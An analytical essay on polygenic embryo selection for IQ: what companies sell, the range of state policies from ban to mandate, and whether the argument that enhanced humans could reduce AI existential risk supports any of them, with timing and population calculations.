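# Parental choice or state programs: which kind of human enhancement policy the AI-risk argument supports

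## Embryo selection, AI risk and the range of possible policies

Embryo selection means testing the genes of several embryos made by in vitro fertilization (IVF) and using the results to choose which one to implant. Couples have long used it to avoid serious inherited diseases. Since 2019 companies have also sold a wider version that ranks embryos by their risk of common illnesses and, at some companies, by their predicted intelligence. Most customers want a healthy or successful child. A small group of people also welcomes the technology because they fear that advanced AI could destroy humanity and think that more intelligent humans would have a better chance of preventing it.

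A government that accepted this reasoning could adopt policies ranging from repealing a ban on embryo selection to fining parents who refuse it. These policies have the same aim but differ in most other ways, so an argument for one may not support another.

### From IVF to polygenic scores

In IVF, a woman takes hormones that make many eggs ripen at once instead of the usual one. A doctor collects the eggs, a laboratory fertilizes them, and within a week the couple has several embryos, perhaps as many as ten. Al Majalla's *How much would you pay for a smarter baby?* reports that one cycle costs $15,000 to $20,000 in the United States and that IVF led to about 100,000 American births in 2024, or 2.8% of all births in the country.

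A couple who have ten embryos and want one child must choose among them. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, doctors first picked whichever embryo looked healthiest, and later began to test for severe disorders that are easy to detect, such as Down syndrome and cystic fibrosis. These older tests count chromosomes or look for a fault in a single gene. The laboratory removes a few cells from the embryo's outer layer, reads their DNA and leaves the rest of the embryo to grow.

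Height, diabetes risk and IQ do not work like cystic fibrosis. Thousands of genetic variants each push the trait up or down by a tiny amount. Researchers estimate these effects by comparing the DNA of very large numbers of people with their measured traits, and then add the effects up for a new person or embryo. The sum is a polygenic score:

score = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

Each x is the number of copies of a variant that the embryo carries (0, 1 or 2), and each b is the estimated effect of one copy.

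A variant's estimated effect may not be causal. A variant may be common among people who did well on tests because their families were richer, in which case the score partly measures family wealth. Comparing siblings is a good check, because they grow up with the same parents and inherit those parents' variants at random. It is also the relevant comparison, because the embryos that parents choose among are siblings too.

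The usual unit for such differences is the standard deviation (SD), which measures how much a trait varies in a population. IQ tests are scaled to an average of 100 and an SD of 15, so about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115, and roughly one in 740 scores above 145, three SDs above average. Siblings differ less than strangers. A reply in the comments on GeneSmith's *The Practical Guide to Superbabies 3* (2026), a guide for prospective parents on the web forum LessWrong, puts the SD among a couple's possible children at 10.6 points. Even with an embryo's score from one of the better predictors, the SD of its eventual IQ is still 9.3. On those figures, an embryo with a predicted advantage of 10 points has about a one in seven chance of growing into a person whose IQ is below the average for the couple's possible children.

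This kind of selection is limited to the embryos a couple has. In the same discussion, the estimated gain from choosing among ten embryos is about 13 points, less than one SD, even with a perfect predictor. Techniques that would escape this limit and shift a trait by several SDs are called strong reprogenetics. One is to grow eggs and sperm from stem cells, so that a couple could choose among hundreds of embryos. Another is repeated selection, in which a laboratory takes the best embryo, grows new eggs or sperm from its cells, makes more embryos and selects again, so that several generations pass without anyone being born. A third is to edit the genetic variants directly.

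None of these is available to parents, though editing has advanced fastest recently. In June 2026, researchers at Columbia University reported that they had edited early human embryos with far less chromosome damage than earlier experiments had caused (D'Agostino, 2026, *Optimized Offspring*). Dieter Egli, who led the work, says the technique is not ready for reproductive use. Even a safe edit at one spot in the genome would fall far short of the many simultaneous edits needed for a large change in IQ.

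### The AI motive, and the word "eugenics"

The people who connect human enhancement with AI expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to outthink people in every field. They regard it as an existential risk, meaning it could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. They think making such systems safe, or governing them wisely, is so hard that very few people now alive can contribute, and that more people of exceptional ability would improve the chance of success. They therefore favor human intelligence amplification, which is any technology that makes people much more intelligent. Genetic selection appeals to them because a weak form of it is already on the market.

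Enthusiasts for the technology disagree about whether its purpose is to reduce AI risk. In the discussion under GeneSmith's guide, one reader wants to reserve the word "superbaby" for a child bright enough to work out how to make AI safe. Another insists that the field does not exist for intelligence amplification or AI risk at all. The disagreement matters for policy because a state that funds a technique to reduce AI risk has a different stake in parents' choices from a state that funds it to help parents have the children they want. Sellers have also taken up the AI theme. Komando (2026), in *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ*, quotes the founder of the screening company Nucleus Genomics: "AI is rapidly getting smarter. Now, humanity can, too."

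Critics call human enhancement eugenics. The word means "good birth" and covers attempts to improve people's inherited qualities by encouraging some to have children and discouraging or preventing others from doing so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eugenics* (2014) traces the modern movement from the British scientist Francis Galton to forced sterilization in the United States and mass murder in Nazi Germany. Liberal eugenics, which the philosopher Nicholas Agar has defended, holds that parents, not the state, should be free to choose their children's genetic traits according to their own ideas of a good life.

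### What companies sell in late 2026

Genomic Prediction opened the market in 2019. Three other American companies, Nucleus, Herasight and Orchid, now get most of the attention, and they differ a good deal in what they score and charge.

Nucleus scores IQ and is the cheapest option for a couple with many embryos. It charges about $6,000 on top of the cost of IVF for up to 20 embryos, according to Komando. The price has hardly changed since the launch in June 2025, when Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby* gave it as $5,999. A package that includes IVF costs about $40,000, D'Agostino reports. According to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* (2026), the company says it can screen for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and predict height, body mass index, hair color, eye color and intelligence.

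Herasight also scores embryos for IQ, in its most expensive service. Al Majalla puts the price of that service, which also covers height and longevity, at "up to $50,000". A public radio report carried by WYSU (2026) gives the same maximum for embryo screening in general. Participants in the LessWrong discussion describe a health-only product at about $20,000. Prices may be changing, since a late November radio episode about the company is titled *The $25,000 Embryo Audit* (2026). Herasight reports in *Building Better Scores For Embryo Screening* that it has developed and validated scores for 17 diseases.

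Orchid advertises a reading of more than 99% of an embryo's genome, with tests for chromosome errors, single-gene disorders and the risk of complex diseases. It does not list an IQ score. The advertised price is $2,500 per embryo, including genetic counseling. An older page, Orchid's *Patient Information*, quotes the same rate, at roughly $12,500 for five embryos. Ten embryos would cost $25,000, about four times what Nucleus charges.

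The best-known claim on the market is Nucleus's figure of 14 IQ points. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* (2026) explains that this figure, 14.3 before rounding, is the expected difference between the highest and lowest predicted scores among ten embryos. Since parents would not deliberately choose the lowest-scoring embryo, an average embryo from the same batch is a better baseline. Against that baseline, the company's own method gives the top embryo an advantage of about 7.2 points, roughly half an SD, while an outside analysis that Komando cites puts it closer to 5. A Herasight scientist has spoken of gains of up to 9 points, according to Fechtel (2026) in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*.

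All these numbers come from statistical models. Nucleus tested its predictor on about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry in the UK Biobank, a large research database, where it explained about 19% of the differences in cognitive scores within families. That did test the score, but nobody can yet test how selecting embryos affects adult IQ, because Genomic Prediction announced the first baby chosen by polygenic score in 2021 and children selected this way are still years from adulthood.

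Professional bodies have mostly been cautious. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM), which represents fertility doctors, concluded in December 2025 that clinics should not offer polygenic screening for now. Susan Klugman, a former president of the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics, told Michigan Public (2026) that current evidence does not support the accuracy or safety of the scores, especially for complicated traits like IQ. In September 2026 the advertising industry's self-regulatory body recommended that Nucleus change or drop several claims, including the suggestion that it can accurately identify the embryo that will have the highest IQ. Nucleus said it would appeal.

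### Seven steps of state involvement

A state can take any of seven positions on a technique like embryo selection. Some of the examples below are historical cases involving older methods, because no government has yet adopted the later positions on embryo selection.

1. Ban: the state forbids the technique. Britain does not allow clinics to screen embryos for height or for the risk of hypertension.
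2. Permission: the state lets companies sell and parents buy. American law leaves IQ scores to the market, and Martschenko and Trejo (2026), in *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits*, call the technology dangerously underregulated.
3. Funding of research: the state pays for knowledge and leaves its use to others, as the United States did with the Human Genome Project.
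4. Untargeted subsidy: public money lowers the price for everyone, whatever trait they choose. A voucher for IVF and embryo testing would be an example.
5. Targeted incentive: the state rewards certain parents or certain genetic choices, for instance with a tax credit for implanting the embryo with the highest IQ score.
6. Official pressure: the choice remains legally open, but officials make refusal costly. Some American judges and states have offered Norplant, a long-acting contraceptive, as a condition of probation or of continued welfare payments.
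7. Mandate: the law imposes a duty and punishes refusal. A statute that fined IVF patients for not testing their embryos would be a mild case. Compulsory sterilization, which several American states practiced into the 1970s, was an extreme one.

The list is ordered from forbidding a technique to requiring it, but state power does not rise steadily along it. Bans and mandates both rely on legal force, and the state does least at the second step. A country can also be at several steps at once. For example, the United States permits polygenic scores, has had a de facto ban on embryo editing since 2016, and paid for much of the research behind both techniques.

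Fifteen American states require health insurers to include IVF in their maternity benefits, and ASRM reports that a bill before Congress, the HOPE Act, would require coverage for infertility care nationwide. These rules are hard to place in the range of policies. They aren't subsidies in the strict sense, because the legal duty falls on insurers and the money comes from everyone who pays premiums. But for a couple deciding whether to use IVF, they work like the fourth step, because they lower the price whichever embryo the couple picks.

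The fifth and sixth steps differ in what happens to a person who refuses. In both cases she can truthfully be told that the decision is hers, but someone who turns down a tax credit is no worse off than before, while someone who turns down Norplant may go to prison or lose the income she lives on.

### "Voluntary" and "private" are different things

Defenders of liberal eugenics usually say the new practices differ from the old in two ways. Individuals carry them out instead of the state, and people choose them freely. The second claim is separate from the first, because a practice is voluntary when people can refuse it without serious loss, whoever carries it out.

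A subsidy for IVF is public, and anyone can decline it. Private action can be hard to resist even when no law or official is involved. Fechtel describes New York parents who saw subway advertisements in the autumn of 2025 with the words "have a smarter baby", in a city where families already compete for places in day care. Nobody has to buy the service, but conscientious parents now have to decide whether to use it. If enough other families buy it, a couple who decline may come to feel that they are putting their own child at a disadvantage.

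Some evidence suggests that parents think in these competitive terms. In a survey published in *Science* in 2023, which Al Majalla cites, 43% of IVF participants said they would use polygenic screening to improve a child's chance of getting into an elite university if it were safe and free. Such universities admit a limited number of students, so one family's gain is largely another's loss. The answers were hypothetical, and few parents have probably felt much pressure yet from other people's selected children, because IVF accounts for 2.8% of American births and polygenic testing is confined to a small and mostly wealthy part of those. If the service became as cheap and common as its sellers hope, the pressure could grow without the state doing anything beyond the second step.

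## What the existential-risk argument needs in order to work

Three writers have done much to connect human enhancement with AI risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and defend this connection on its companion website. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen worked on AI safety before turning to genetics. He now promotes reprogenetics (all techniques that influence which genes a future child receives) through essays and an organization, the Berkeley Genomics Project.

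Their writings together rest on five premises:

1. AGI would probably destroy humanity if someone built it with anything like today's understanding.
2. The main obstacle to making it safe is a shortage of insight, which more money or more researchers of present ability would not cure.
3. Much more intelligent people could supply that insight, or could find a way to keep a ban on AGI in force.
4. Enough such people can exist, and grow up, before anyone builds AGI.
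5. They would lower the risk more than they raised it.

Anyone who accepts all five premises has a reason to speed up human intelligence amplification. People who doubt that AGI is so dangerous can reject the first premise and need not consider the rest. Those who fear it still have to ask whether amplification could work in time, and whether a more intelligent population would prevent the disaster or bring it on sooner.

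### One or two steps beyond Einstein

Yudkowsky and Soares start from the alignment problem, which is how to build an AI whose goals reliably match what people want. *Why would making humans smarter help?* describes this problem as solvable in principle but far beyond present researchers, who cannot yet tell a real solution from one that only looks right. It compares them to alchemists, who sincerely believed they were learning to make gold. In most sciences, failed experiments eventually correct such self-deception. But Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the first serious failure with a machine much smarter than its makers would kill everyone, so somebody has to get the theory right beforehand.

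A few people have reached correct theories by hard thinking from very little evidence, as Einstein did with general relativity. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem* suggests that people "one or two steps beyond Einstein" might notice their own rationalizations and stop trusting clever ideas that don't work. Even if they failed at alignment, they might design better treaties and policies, and they might speed up medicine and science so much that rushing to build superhuman AI would be harder to justify.

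Yudkowsky and Soares think it very uncertain that the plan would work, and they want humanity to explore other strategies too. They also leave the choice of policy open, writing that people can argue about whether augmentation should be "illegal or subsidized" once the immediate danger is past.

*Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (Benson-Tilsen, 2024) sets a goal of "many people who are 7 SDs above the mean" in cognitive ability. That would be an IQ of 205, a score no test can measure. Benson-Tilsen reasons that about one person in a billion is 6 SDs above the mean, so the world already has a handful of them, and the problem remains unsolved. About one in a trillion is 7 SDs above, so probably nobody alive qualifies. On this reasoning, going beyond 7 SDs would add biological risk for no clear need.

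This reasoning shows that such people would be new, but not that they would succeed, since nobody has measured how progress on alignment depends on intelligence. In the same essay, Benson-Tilsen estimates that strong selection with existing polygenic scores could add about 50 IQ points (3.3 SDs), which would bring an average child to 150, well short of the target of 205. Reaching 205 would require much better polygenic scores, or parents whose children would be exceptional anyway. The embryo selection now on sale adds about half an SD.

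### What ten years are worth

The usual objection is that AGI will arrive before the children grow up. Benson-Tilsen replies with a calculation. Suppose that AGI has the same chance h of arriving in each year, given that it has not arrived yet. The chance of reaching year t without it is then (1 − h)ᵗ. Suppose also that the enhanced generation ends the danger for good at some date. Moving that date from year 50 to year 40 saves the world in exactly those cases where AGI would have arrived between the two, so the benefit is

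(1 − h)⁴⁰ − (1 − h)⁵⁰

With h at 10%, 0.9⁴⁰ is 1.48% and 0.9⁵⁰ is 0.52%, a difference of about 1 percentage point of existential risk. With h at 5%, the figures are 12.9% and 7.7%, a difference of about 5 points. Benson-Tilsen argues in *New cause area* (2026) that even a one-point reduction is a good return. That is hard to dispute if the reduction is real, because 1% of eight billion lives is 80 million.

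The same formula works for other rates:

| Chance of AGI each year | Year by which AGI is as likely as not | Chance of reaching year 40 without AGI | Gain from a rescue in year 40 instead of year 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3 | 0.01% | 0.01 points |
| 10% | 7 | 1.5% | 1 point |
| 5% | 14 | 13% | 5 points |
| 1% | 69 | 67% | 6 points |

If the risk of AI catastrophe is 10% a year, human enhancement has a more than 98% chance of arriving too late, even with the ten-year speed-up. Benson-Tilsen claims only that a slim chance is worth improving.

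*The benefit of intervening sooner* (2022) presents a more detailed model. It assumes that enhanced people cannot solve alignment during the first 20 years after a method of enhancement is developed. They then work through ten successive stages of research that average two years each, so the solution arrives on average 40 years after the method. If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, having the method in 5 years instead of 10 lowers the risk by 2.3 percentage points, and having it in 10 years instead of 15 lowers it by 1.8.

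Benson-Tilsen acknowledges two simplifying assumptions: AGI means certain ruin unless the plan succeeds first, and the enhanced researchers are almost sure to succeed if they get enough time. The estimated gains depend mostly on the second assumption. Anyone who gives the researchers a one in five chance of succeeding has to divide every gain by five, so 5 points becomes 1 and 1 point becomes 0.2.

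The model also assumes that the plan does not affect when AGI arrives. If some of the enhanced people went to work on AGI, the yearly chance of its arriving would rise just as the plan was close to succeeding. The formula has no term for this, so the benefit it calculates can be small or large but never negative.

### The clock in late 2026

A child born today needs at least 15 to 20 years to contribute anything, and a commenter on *New cause area* thinks 20 to 25 is more realistic for a working researcher. Strong reprogenetics does not exist yet, so today's children cannot have the large gains. A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026; HIA stands for human intelligence amplification) guesses that the technique could be developed within five or ten years for $200 million to $1 billion. If so, the first strongly enhanced children would be born in the 2030s and start research in the 2050s.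 Benson-Tilsen accepts that the approach is almost useless if AGI comes within 15 years.

Several well-informed people now expect it much sooner than that. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and perhaps as early as next year. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) was at least most of a decade away.

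Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, is more alarmed. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano opened a lecture in Toronto the same month by saying that the risk of an AI takeover within three years is high.

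In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at around 20%, while the other guest, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, puts it above 50%. An intelligence explosion would be a feedback loop in which AI improves AI research until it surpasses every human expert. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

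These dates fit into the table only roughly, because full automation and the arrival of a lethal AGI are different events. Erdil's median of 2040 is what a constant 5% chance a year would produce, which is consistent with Benson-Tilsen's more favorable case. Patel's forecast implies a rate closer to 20% a year, at which the benefit almost disappears.

Someone who cannot decide between the two forecasts can average the gains. Even with a weight of 75% on Patel's forecast and 25% on Erdil's, the average gain is 1.3 points, nearly all of it from the possibility that Patel is wrong. This is probably the best defense of the plan's timing at the end of 2026. It requires only some real doubt about the short forecasts, and Benson-Tilsen thinks nobody should be more than 80% confident of AGI within 15 years.

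Benson-Tilsen's grounds for that doubt have weakened. Benson-Tilsen argues that current systems acquired their skills by absorbing what people had already worked out, and that they remain poor at learning from few examples and forming good new concepts, so the field may still lack ideas that AGI requires. Yet in 2026 OpenAI's system took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem on the equations of fluid flow, which had no published proof to imitate. Patel describes hundreds of other important results on questions that had occupied leading mathematicians and computer scientists for decades. However they work, these systems can go well beyond the solutions in their training data.

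A narrower version of the claim still holds. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or discover profound new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities, and that AI research needs them even less. An AI company can find out by experiment whether a training method works, and it does not much care about the theory. Patel also cites an assessment by METR, an independent evaluator, that the pace of Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks has doubled within a year, mostly because AI now helps with the research.

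If Ord and Patel are both right, AI may learn to build its own successors before it can do the conceptual work needed to make them safe. Human insight would then be more valuable than Benson-Tilsen supposes, but there would be less time to raise the people who might have it.

### Why the plan needs a long pause

Without a pause in AI development, the enhanced generation will probably arrive too late. Yudkowsky and Soares say that making people smarter than Einstein is not a plan for surviving 2028 or 2032. They want a large number of enhanced researchers to have years or decades to work, and do not expect them to win a race against AI companies. They therefore think governments must first shut down frontier AI development.

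Benson-Tilsen also puts a pause first, but argues that a pause alone would not be enough. *HIA and X-risk part 2* distinguishes "Red" research, which scales up proven ideas in huge training runs, from "Blue" research, which looks for new theoretical ideas. Regulators can detect the data centers that Red research needs. Blue research needs little more than ordinary computers and conversation, so it would probably continue under a ban and make AGI easier to build every year. On this view, a pause will eventually fail, and its value depends on whether someone uses the time to find a permanent solution.

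The table shows how much the plan would gain from a pause. If a pause cut the yearly chance of AGI from 10% to 1%, the chance of reaching year 40 without AGI would rise from 1.5% to 67%, and a ten-year speed-up would add 6 percentage points instead of 1. But the pause would have to be very long. Under the 2022 model, even if the technique were ready in five years, there would be no chance of a solution for 25 years, and the average wait would be 45. Christiano wants a pause for a more immediate purpose, to stop AI companies from improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and secrets from theft. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause at all.

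A long pause would also help unenhanced researchers. With 45 years to work on alignment, they might solve it themselves, and enhancement would then have added little. The plan's defenders have to hold that these researchers would fail even with a decades-long pause and plenty of money. They may be right, but the field's slow progress so far is weak evidence for that, because the field is young and has had neither.

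### Whether smarter people would make things worse

Some enhanced people would take jobs at AI companies. Benson-Tilsen takes this seriously enough to devote *HIA and X-risk part 2* to how amplification could backfire, after making the case for it in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025).

The favorable case includes a reversal test. Hardly anyone thinks that making people less intelligent would reduce the danger from AI, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were the safest, so a higher level is probably safer. The later essay answers that societies have adapted to people's present abilities, and that a sudden change could weaken the institutions that keep dangerous research in check. If so, it is no coincidence that the present level is relatively safe.

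A better reply is that extra intelligence should help more with making an AGI safe than with building one at all. Someone who only wants a powerful system can try repeatedly and learn from each failure, but someone who wants a safe one may get a single attempt, and succeeding the first time requires foresight and theory. Benson-Tilsen adds that very intelligent researchers would find the danger harder to ignore, especially if most people obviously brighter than them were warning about it.

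Work on making AI more powerful turns talent into progress very efficiently. Researchers can divide it among many people and test their ideas quickly, and it pays extremely well. Alignment research gives little feedback, and each idea tends to depend on earlier ones. Benson-Tilsen infers that alignment gains most from adding extremely able people, whereas work on AI's power also gains from adding people only somewhat brighter than average. If that is right, a program that gave millions of children an extra 5 or 10 IQ points could increase the danger.

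One commenter on the essay estimates that about 11 million people would score above 145 if the whole world had the distribution that IQ tests use, though later estimates in the thread are lower. Almost none of these people work on AI risk, even now. The commenter concludes that strategic competence, roughly the ability to see which problems matter most, has surprisingly little to do with intelligence. This is some of the only evidence from real people in the dispute, and it counts against the hope that intelligence by itself makes people work on AI risk. It is weaker evidence against the plan as a whole, which would work if a small minority took an interest and had the ability to succeed.

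The argument also depends on what enhanced people would value. The AI researcher Beren Millidge thinks human amplification has a "deeper and more intractable alignment problem" than AI does. *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future* quotes this claim and disputes it, arguing that modified humans would still resemble us and grow up in families and communities, so their values should resemble ours too. It also argues that they would need the same air and food as everyone else, that the change would take decades, and that no single company would control it. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that humans come "pre-aligned" in a way machines do not.

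These replies are fairly convincing about modest changes, or about a few exceptional people living among billions of others. They are less convincing at 7 SDs, a level nobody has any experience with. *Positives* would count a future in which enhanced people killed everyone else as very bad, but still as a human future. Most parents and voters would want a stronger guarantee.

Intelligence also doesn't guarantee wisdom. *HIA and X-risk part 2* compares people who gain only in IQ to a three-year-old with an adult's strength and a toddler's self-control. Benson-Tilsen answers that good judgment is itself a difficult mental task, so more brainpower should help with it. That may be partly true, but companies can select for intelligence because researchers have tests for it, and no comparable test exists for wisdom.

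Yudkowsky and Soares would handle the problem by carefully assembling a team whose members are visibly altruistic from the start, gain intelligence only slowly and work in a well-designed institution. Benson-Tilsen assumes that anyone can use the technology, because restricting it to morally good people seems unworkable and ethically fraught. This disagreement affects policy because a government cannot easily assemble such a team while leaving every genetic choice to parents.

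### Faster alternatives

Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up, and adults can consent. Benson-Tilsen would probably switch to this approach if someone funded a Manhattan Project-scale effort, but otherwise expects it to take decades too. Genetic studies can draw on the many genetically different people already alive, while a new treatment for adult brains would need its own slow and costly experiments. Brain implants today provide fewer than 10,000 connections, and Benson-Tilsen thinks a large effect would probably take more than a million. The *Overview* gives an optimistic ceiling of 2 or 3 SDs for gene editing in adult brains, because the brain has already developed and many of its cells would not receive the edits.

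That ceiling is less of an obstacle than it seems, because a scientist who is already 4 SDs above average would reach 6 or 7, without a 20-year wait. If the method worked, the AI-risk argument would depend little on parents or embryos. Nobody has yet shown that it works, so we can hardly count on it, but the possibility is a reason to fund research on adults as well.

Automated safety research could be faster still. Christiano hopes that AI systems will work out how to align their successors during an intelligence explosion, though he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI able to solve a problem that defeats the best human researchers would already be dangerous. People would also have no reliable way to check its answer, unlike a mathematical proof, which a computer can check step by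 step.

The objection may well be correct, but it doesn't make the plan work any sooner. If AI development continues at its current pace, automated research, whatever its faults, is one of the few approaches that could produce results before AGI. Enhancement is a serious alternative only if a pause in AI development lasts for decades.

### What a policy would have to deliver

The argument supports a policy if it would soon produce large gains in intelligence in enough people, some of whom then choose to work on AI risk. The gains have to be large because the premises concern insights beyond anyone now alive, and because smaller gains might help AI companies more than they help alignment. They have to come soon because the danger grows with delay. If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, every year of delay around the forties adds about half a percentage point of risk, so a policy that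 provoked ten years of lawsuits or a public backlash could do more harm than good.

The argument needs many enhanced people because intelligence alone is not enough to solve alignment. The work may also require patience, philosophical judgment and a willingness to find faults in one's own ideas, and laboratories cannot select for most of these traits. Benson-Tilsen hopes that, among many enhanced people, a few will have them by luck. Those few would also have to want to work on alignment. A government might offer them salaries and good institutions in the 2050s, but it cannot force people to have original ideas.

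The argument does not require a higher population average. A commenter on *New cause area* wrote that the Lead Exposure Elimination Project, a charity, can raise IQ for less than a dollar a point, and doubted that anything could beat it. Benson-Tilsen called that a fantastic intervention if the figure is true, but wanted "specifically more very very smart people". Another commenter replied that the world may be short of people to carry out existing ideas, in which case the average would matter more. That is a reasonable view of poverty or public health, but it does not fit an argument whose premise is that nobody has the right ideas yet. Raising the world's average by half an SD would be an enormous achievement, but if intelligence follows a normal curve that far out, there would probably still be nobody at 7 SDs.

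## How many very able people each policy would produce

A policy can help the AI-risk plan by making a technique stronger, so that each child gains more, or by getting more parents to use it. Research funding mostly strengthens the technique, while subsidies, rewards and legal duties mostly increase its use. A rough calculation shows that strength matters far more for abilities as rare as the plan requires.

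### What choosing the best of ten embryos adds

Suppose someone draws numbers at random from a normal (bell-shaped) curve with an average of 0 and an SD of 1. A single draw averages 0. The larger of two draws averages 0.56, the largest of ten averages 1.54, and the largest of 500 still averages only 3.04. The formula for the expected maximum of n draws is

Eₙ = ∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

where φ(x) is the height of the curve at x and Φ(x) is the share of the curve below x. Any of the n draws can be the one that lands at x, and the other n − 1 must all fall below it.

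Choosing among embryos works the same way, except that parents can rank only the predicted IQs, which vary less than the real ones. The average gain from implanting the embryo with the highest prediction is

gain = Eₙ × r × s

Here s is the SD of IQ among a couple's possible children, and r is the correlation between score and IQ among siblings. Their product is the spread of the predictions. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, from the genetics newsletter The Infinitesimal, also says that the calculation needs only the variation and the score's accuracy within families.

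Nucleus's advertised numbers fit this formula. Its model explains about 19% of the differences within families, so r is the square root of 0.19, or 0.44. With s at 10.6 points, the predictions have an SD of about 4.6 points. The best of ten embryos should then beat the average one by 1.54 × 4.6, or about 7 points. The worst should fall about 7 points below average, which makes the gap between best and worst about 14 points, close to the 14.3 that Nucleus reports. Radar Digital reports that the company's gap drops to 10.8 points with five embryos, which means a gain of 5.4 points over the average embryo.

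| Embryos to choose from | Expected maximum (SDs) | Gain at Nucleus's stated accuracy | Gain with a perfect genetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.6 points | 5 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 5.4 points | 10 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.1 points | 13 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 12 points | 21 points |
| 500 | 3.04 | 14 points | 26 points |

The last column is based on the 13-point ceiling for ten embryos mentioned earlier, which implies a spread of about 8.4 points. The rest of the 10.6-point spread comes from upbringing and chance, which no DNA test can detect. Better scores could therefore at most nearly double today's gain. Even a perfect score and 500 embryos would add only about 1.7 SDs.

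### How accurate the scores are between siblings

Every figure in the third column depends on r, and the evidence on r is mixed. Nucleus's sibling test was large, but the company was testing its own product. If the outside estimate of 5 points that Komando cites also refers to ten embryos, it implies a score that explains about 9% of the differences within families, half the share Nucleus reports.

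*Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs* (Lin, Procopio and colleagues, 2025) also gives reason for caution. It used data on 3,306 pairs of non-identical twins and 6,972 unrelated people from a long-running British study. Non-identical twins differ genetically as much as ordinary siblings do but are the same age, so age differences don't affect the comparison. For cognitive and educational traits, only about half of the scores' predictive power came from differences within families. The rest came from differences between families and was largely explained by socioeconomic status. Scores for height and body mass index kept most of their predictive power when siblings were compared, so the weaker result for intelligence is probably not a fault of the method.

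Lin and colleagues estimate that the best polygenic scores predict 11% of the variance in cognitive abilities among unrelated people. *What do polygenic scores really predict?* (Lin, 2026), a plain-language account, gives "up to 18%" for cognitive and educational outcomes together, but that figure comes from school achievement. If the scores predict half as much of the variance between siblings as between unrelated people, choosing the best of ten embryos gains a little under 4 IQ points. If the correlation is half as large, the gain is under 3.

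The twin study does not refute the companies' figures. It scored intelligence with results from a 2018 genetic study, and the companies have had years to improve on that. Short tests also make genetic scores look less predictive than they are. UK Biobank's reasoning test has 13 questions, and the results of people who take it twice correlate at only about 0.6. A genetic score that explains 12% of sibling differences on such a test would explain about 20% of the differences in the underlying ability, because much of what it fails to predict is noise. This correction is reasonable for embryos, since parents care about the child's ability rather than a result on one short test. But a corrected percentage can be two thirds higher than an uncorrected one for the same genetic score.

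A fair estimate of the gain from selecting among ten embryos is 5 to 7 IQ points, though the lower figure is perhaps safer. This is an average over many families, so no single family can count on it. At Nucleus's stated accuracy, the higher-scoring of two sibling embryos would grow up to have the higher IQ about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, which is a real advantage but far from enough to reliably identify the brightest child.

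### What earlier forecasts expected

Shulman and Bostrom's *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014) was one of the first serious attempts to work out what selection could do. They expected selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the following 50 years, although large gains could build up over several generations. But they thought combining selection with eggs and sperm grown from stem cells might allow very large changes.

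The pseudonymous writer Gwern extended their work in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, using the best data of 2016 and 2017. Choosing among ten embryos with the best genetic score then available would have added about 3 IQ points. Gwern estimated a maximum gain of 9 points, because the common variants that standard tests read accounted for about a third of the variation in intelligence scores. Nucleus now claims more than twice the 2016 gain. But Gwern predicted that the realistic benefit, after losses during IVF, would never exceed about half a standard deviation (7.5 points), and nothing on sale today contradicts that.

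### The policies compared

The following example is illustrative. It uses 3.6 million births a year, roughly the American total, and counts the children whose adult IQ would be at least 4 SDs above average, or 160. It assumes that IQ follows a normal curve and that selection shifts the curve without changing its width. If the technique adds g SDs, the number of children who pass a threshold T is

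number = births using the technique × Q(T − g)

where Q(z) is the share of a normal curve that lies more than z SDs above its average.

Without selection, one child in about 31,600 passes, or 114 a year. Suppose the state made everyone use embryo selection, leaving aside whether anything could justify such a law, and the average gain was 0.5 SD, or 7.5 points. A child who would otherwise have been 3.5 SDs above the old average would then pass. About one child in 4,300 would have been at least that far above it, so about 840 a year would pass. This small rise in the average would therefore produce about seven times as many children who pass.

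A small shift in a trait's average often has a large effect on the number of people at the extremes. The Infinitesimal reports a similar effect for diseases that appear when underlying risk crosses a threshold. With some current genetic scores, choosing the lowest-risk embryo can cut the relative risk of such a disease by close to half, although selection moves a continuous trait only a little.

Suppose parents voluntarily use selection for 0.5% of births, or 18,000 a year. That would be about a fifth of current IVF births if IVF accounts for 2.8% of all births, or a quarter if it accounts for 2%, Komando's rounder figure. About 4 of these children would pass the threshold with a gain of 0.5 SD, and about 2,900 would with a gain of 3 SDs.

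A targeted scheme could recruit the same number of couples but choose those whose children would already average 1.2 SDs above the mean, an IQ of 118. With the 0.5 SD technique, about 190 of their children would pass, though about 46 of those would have passed without it. The table covers only children born with the technique, except in the first row.

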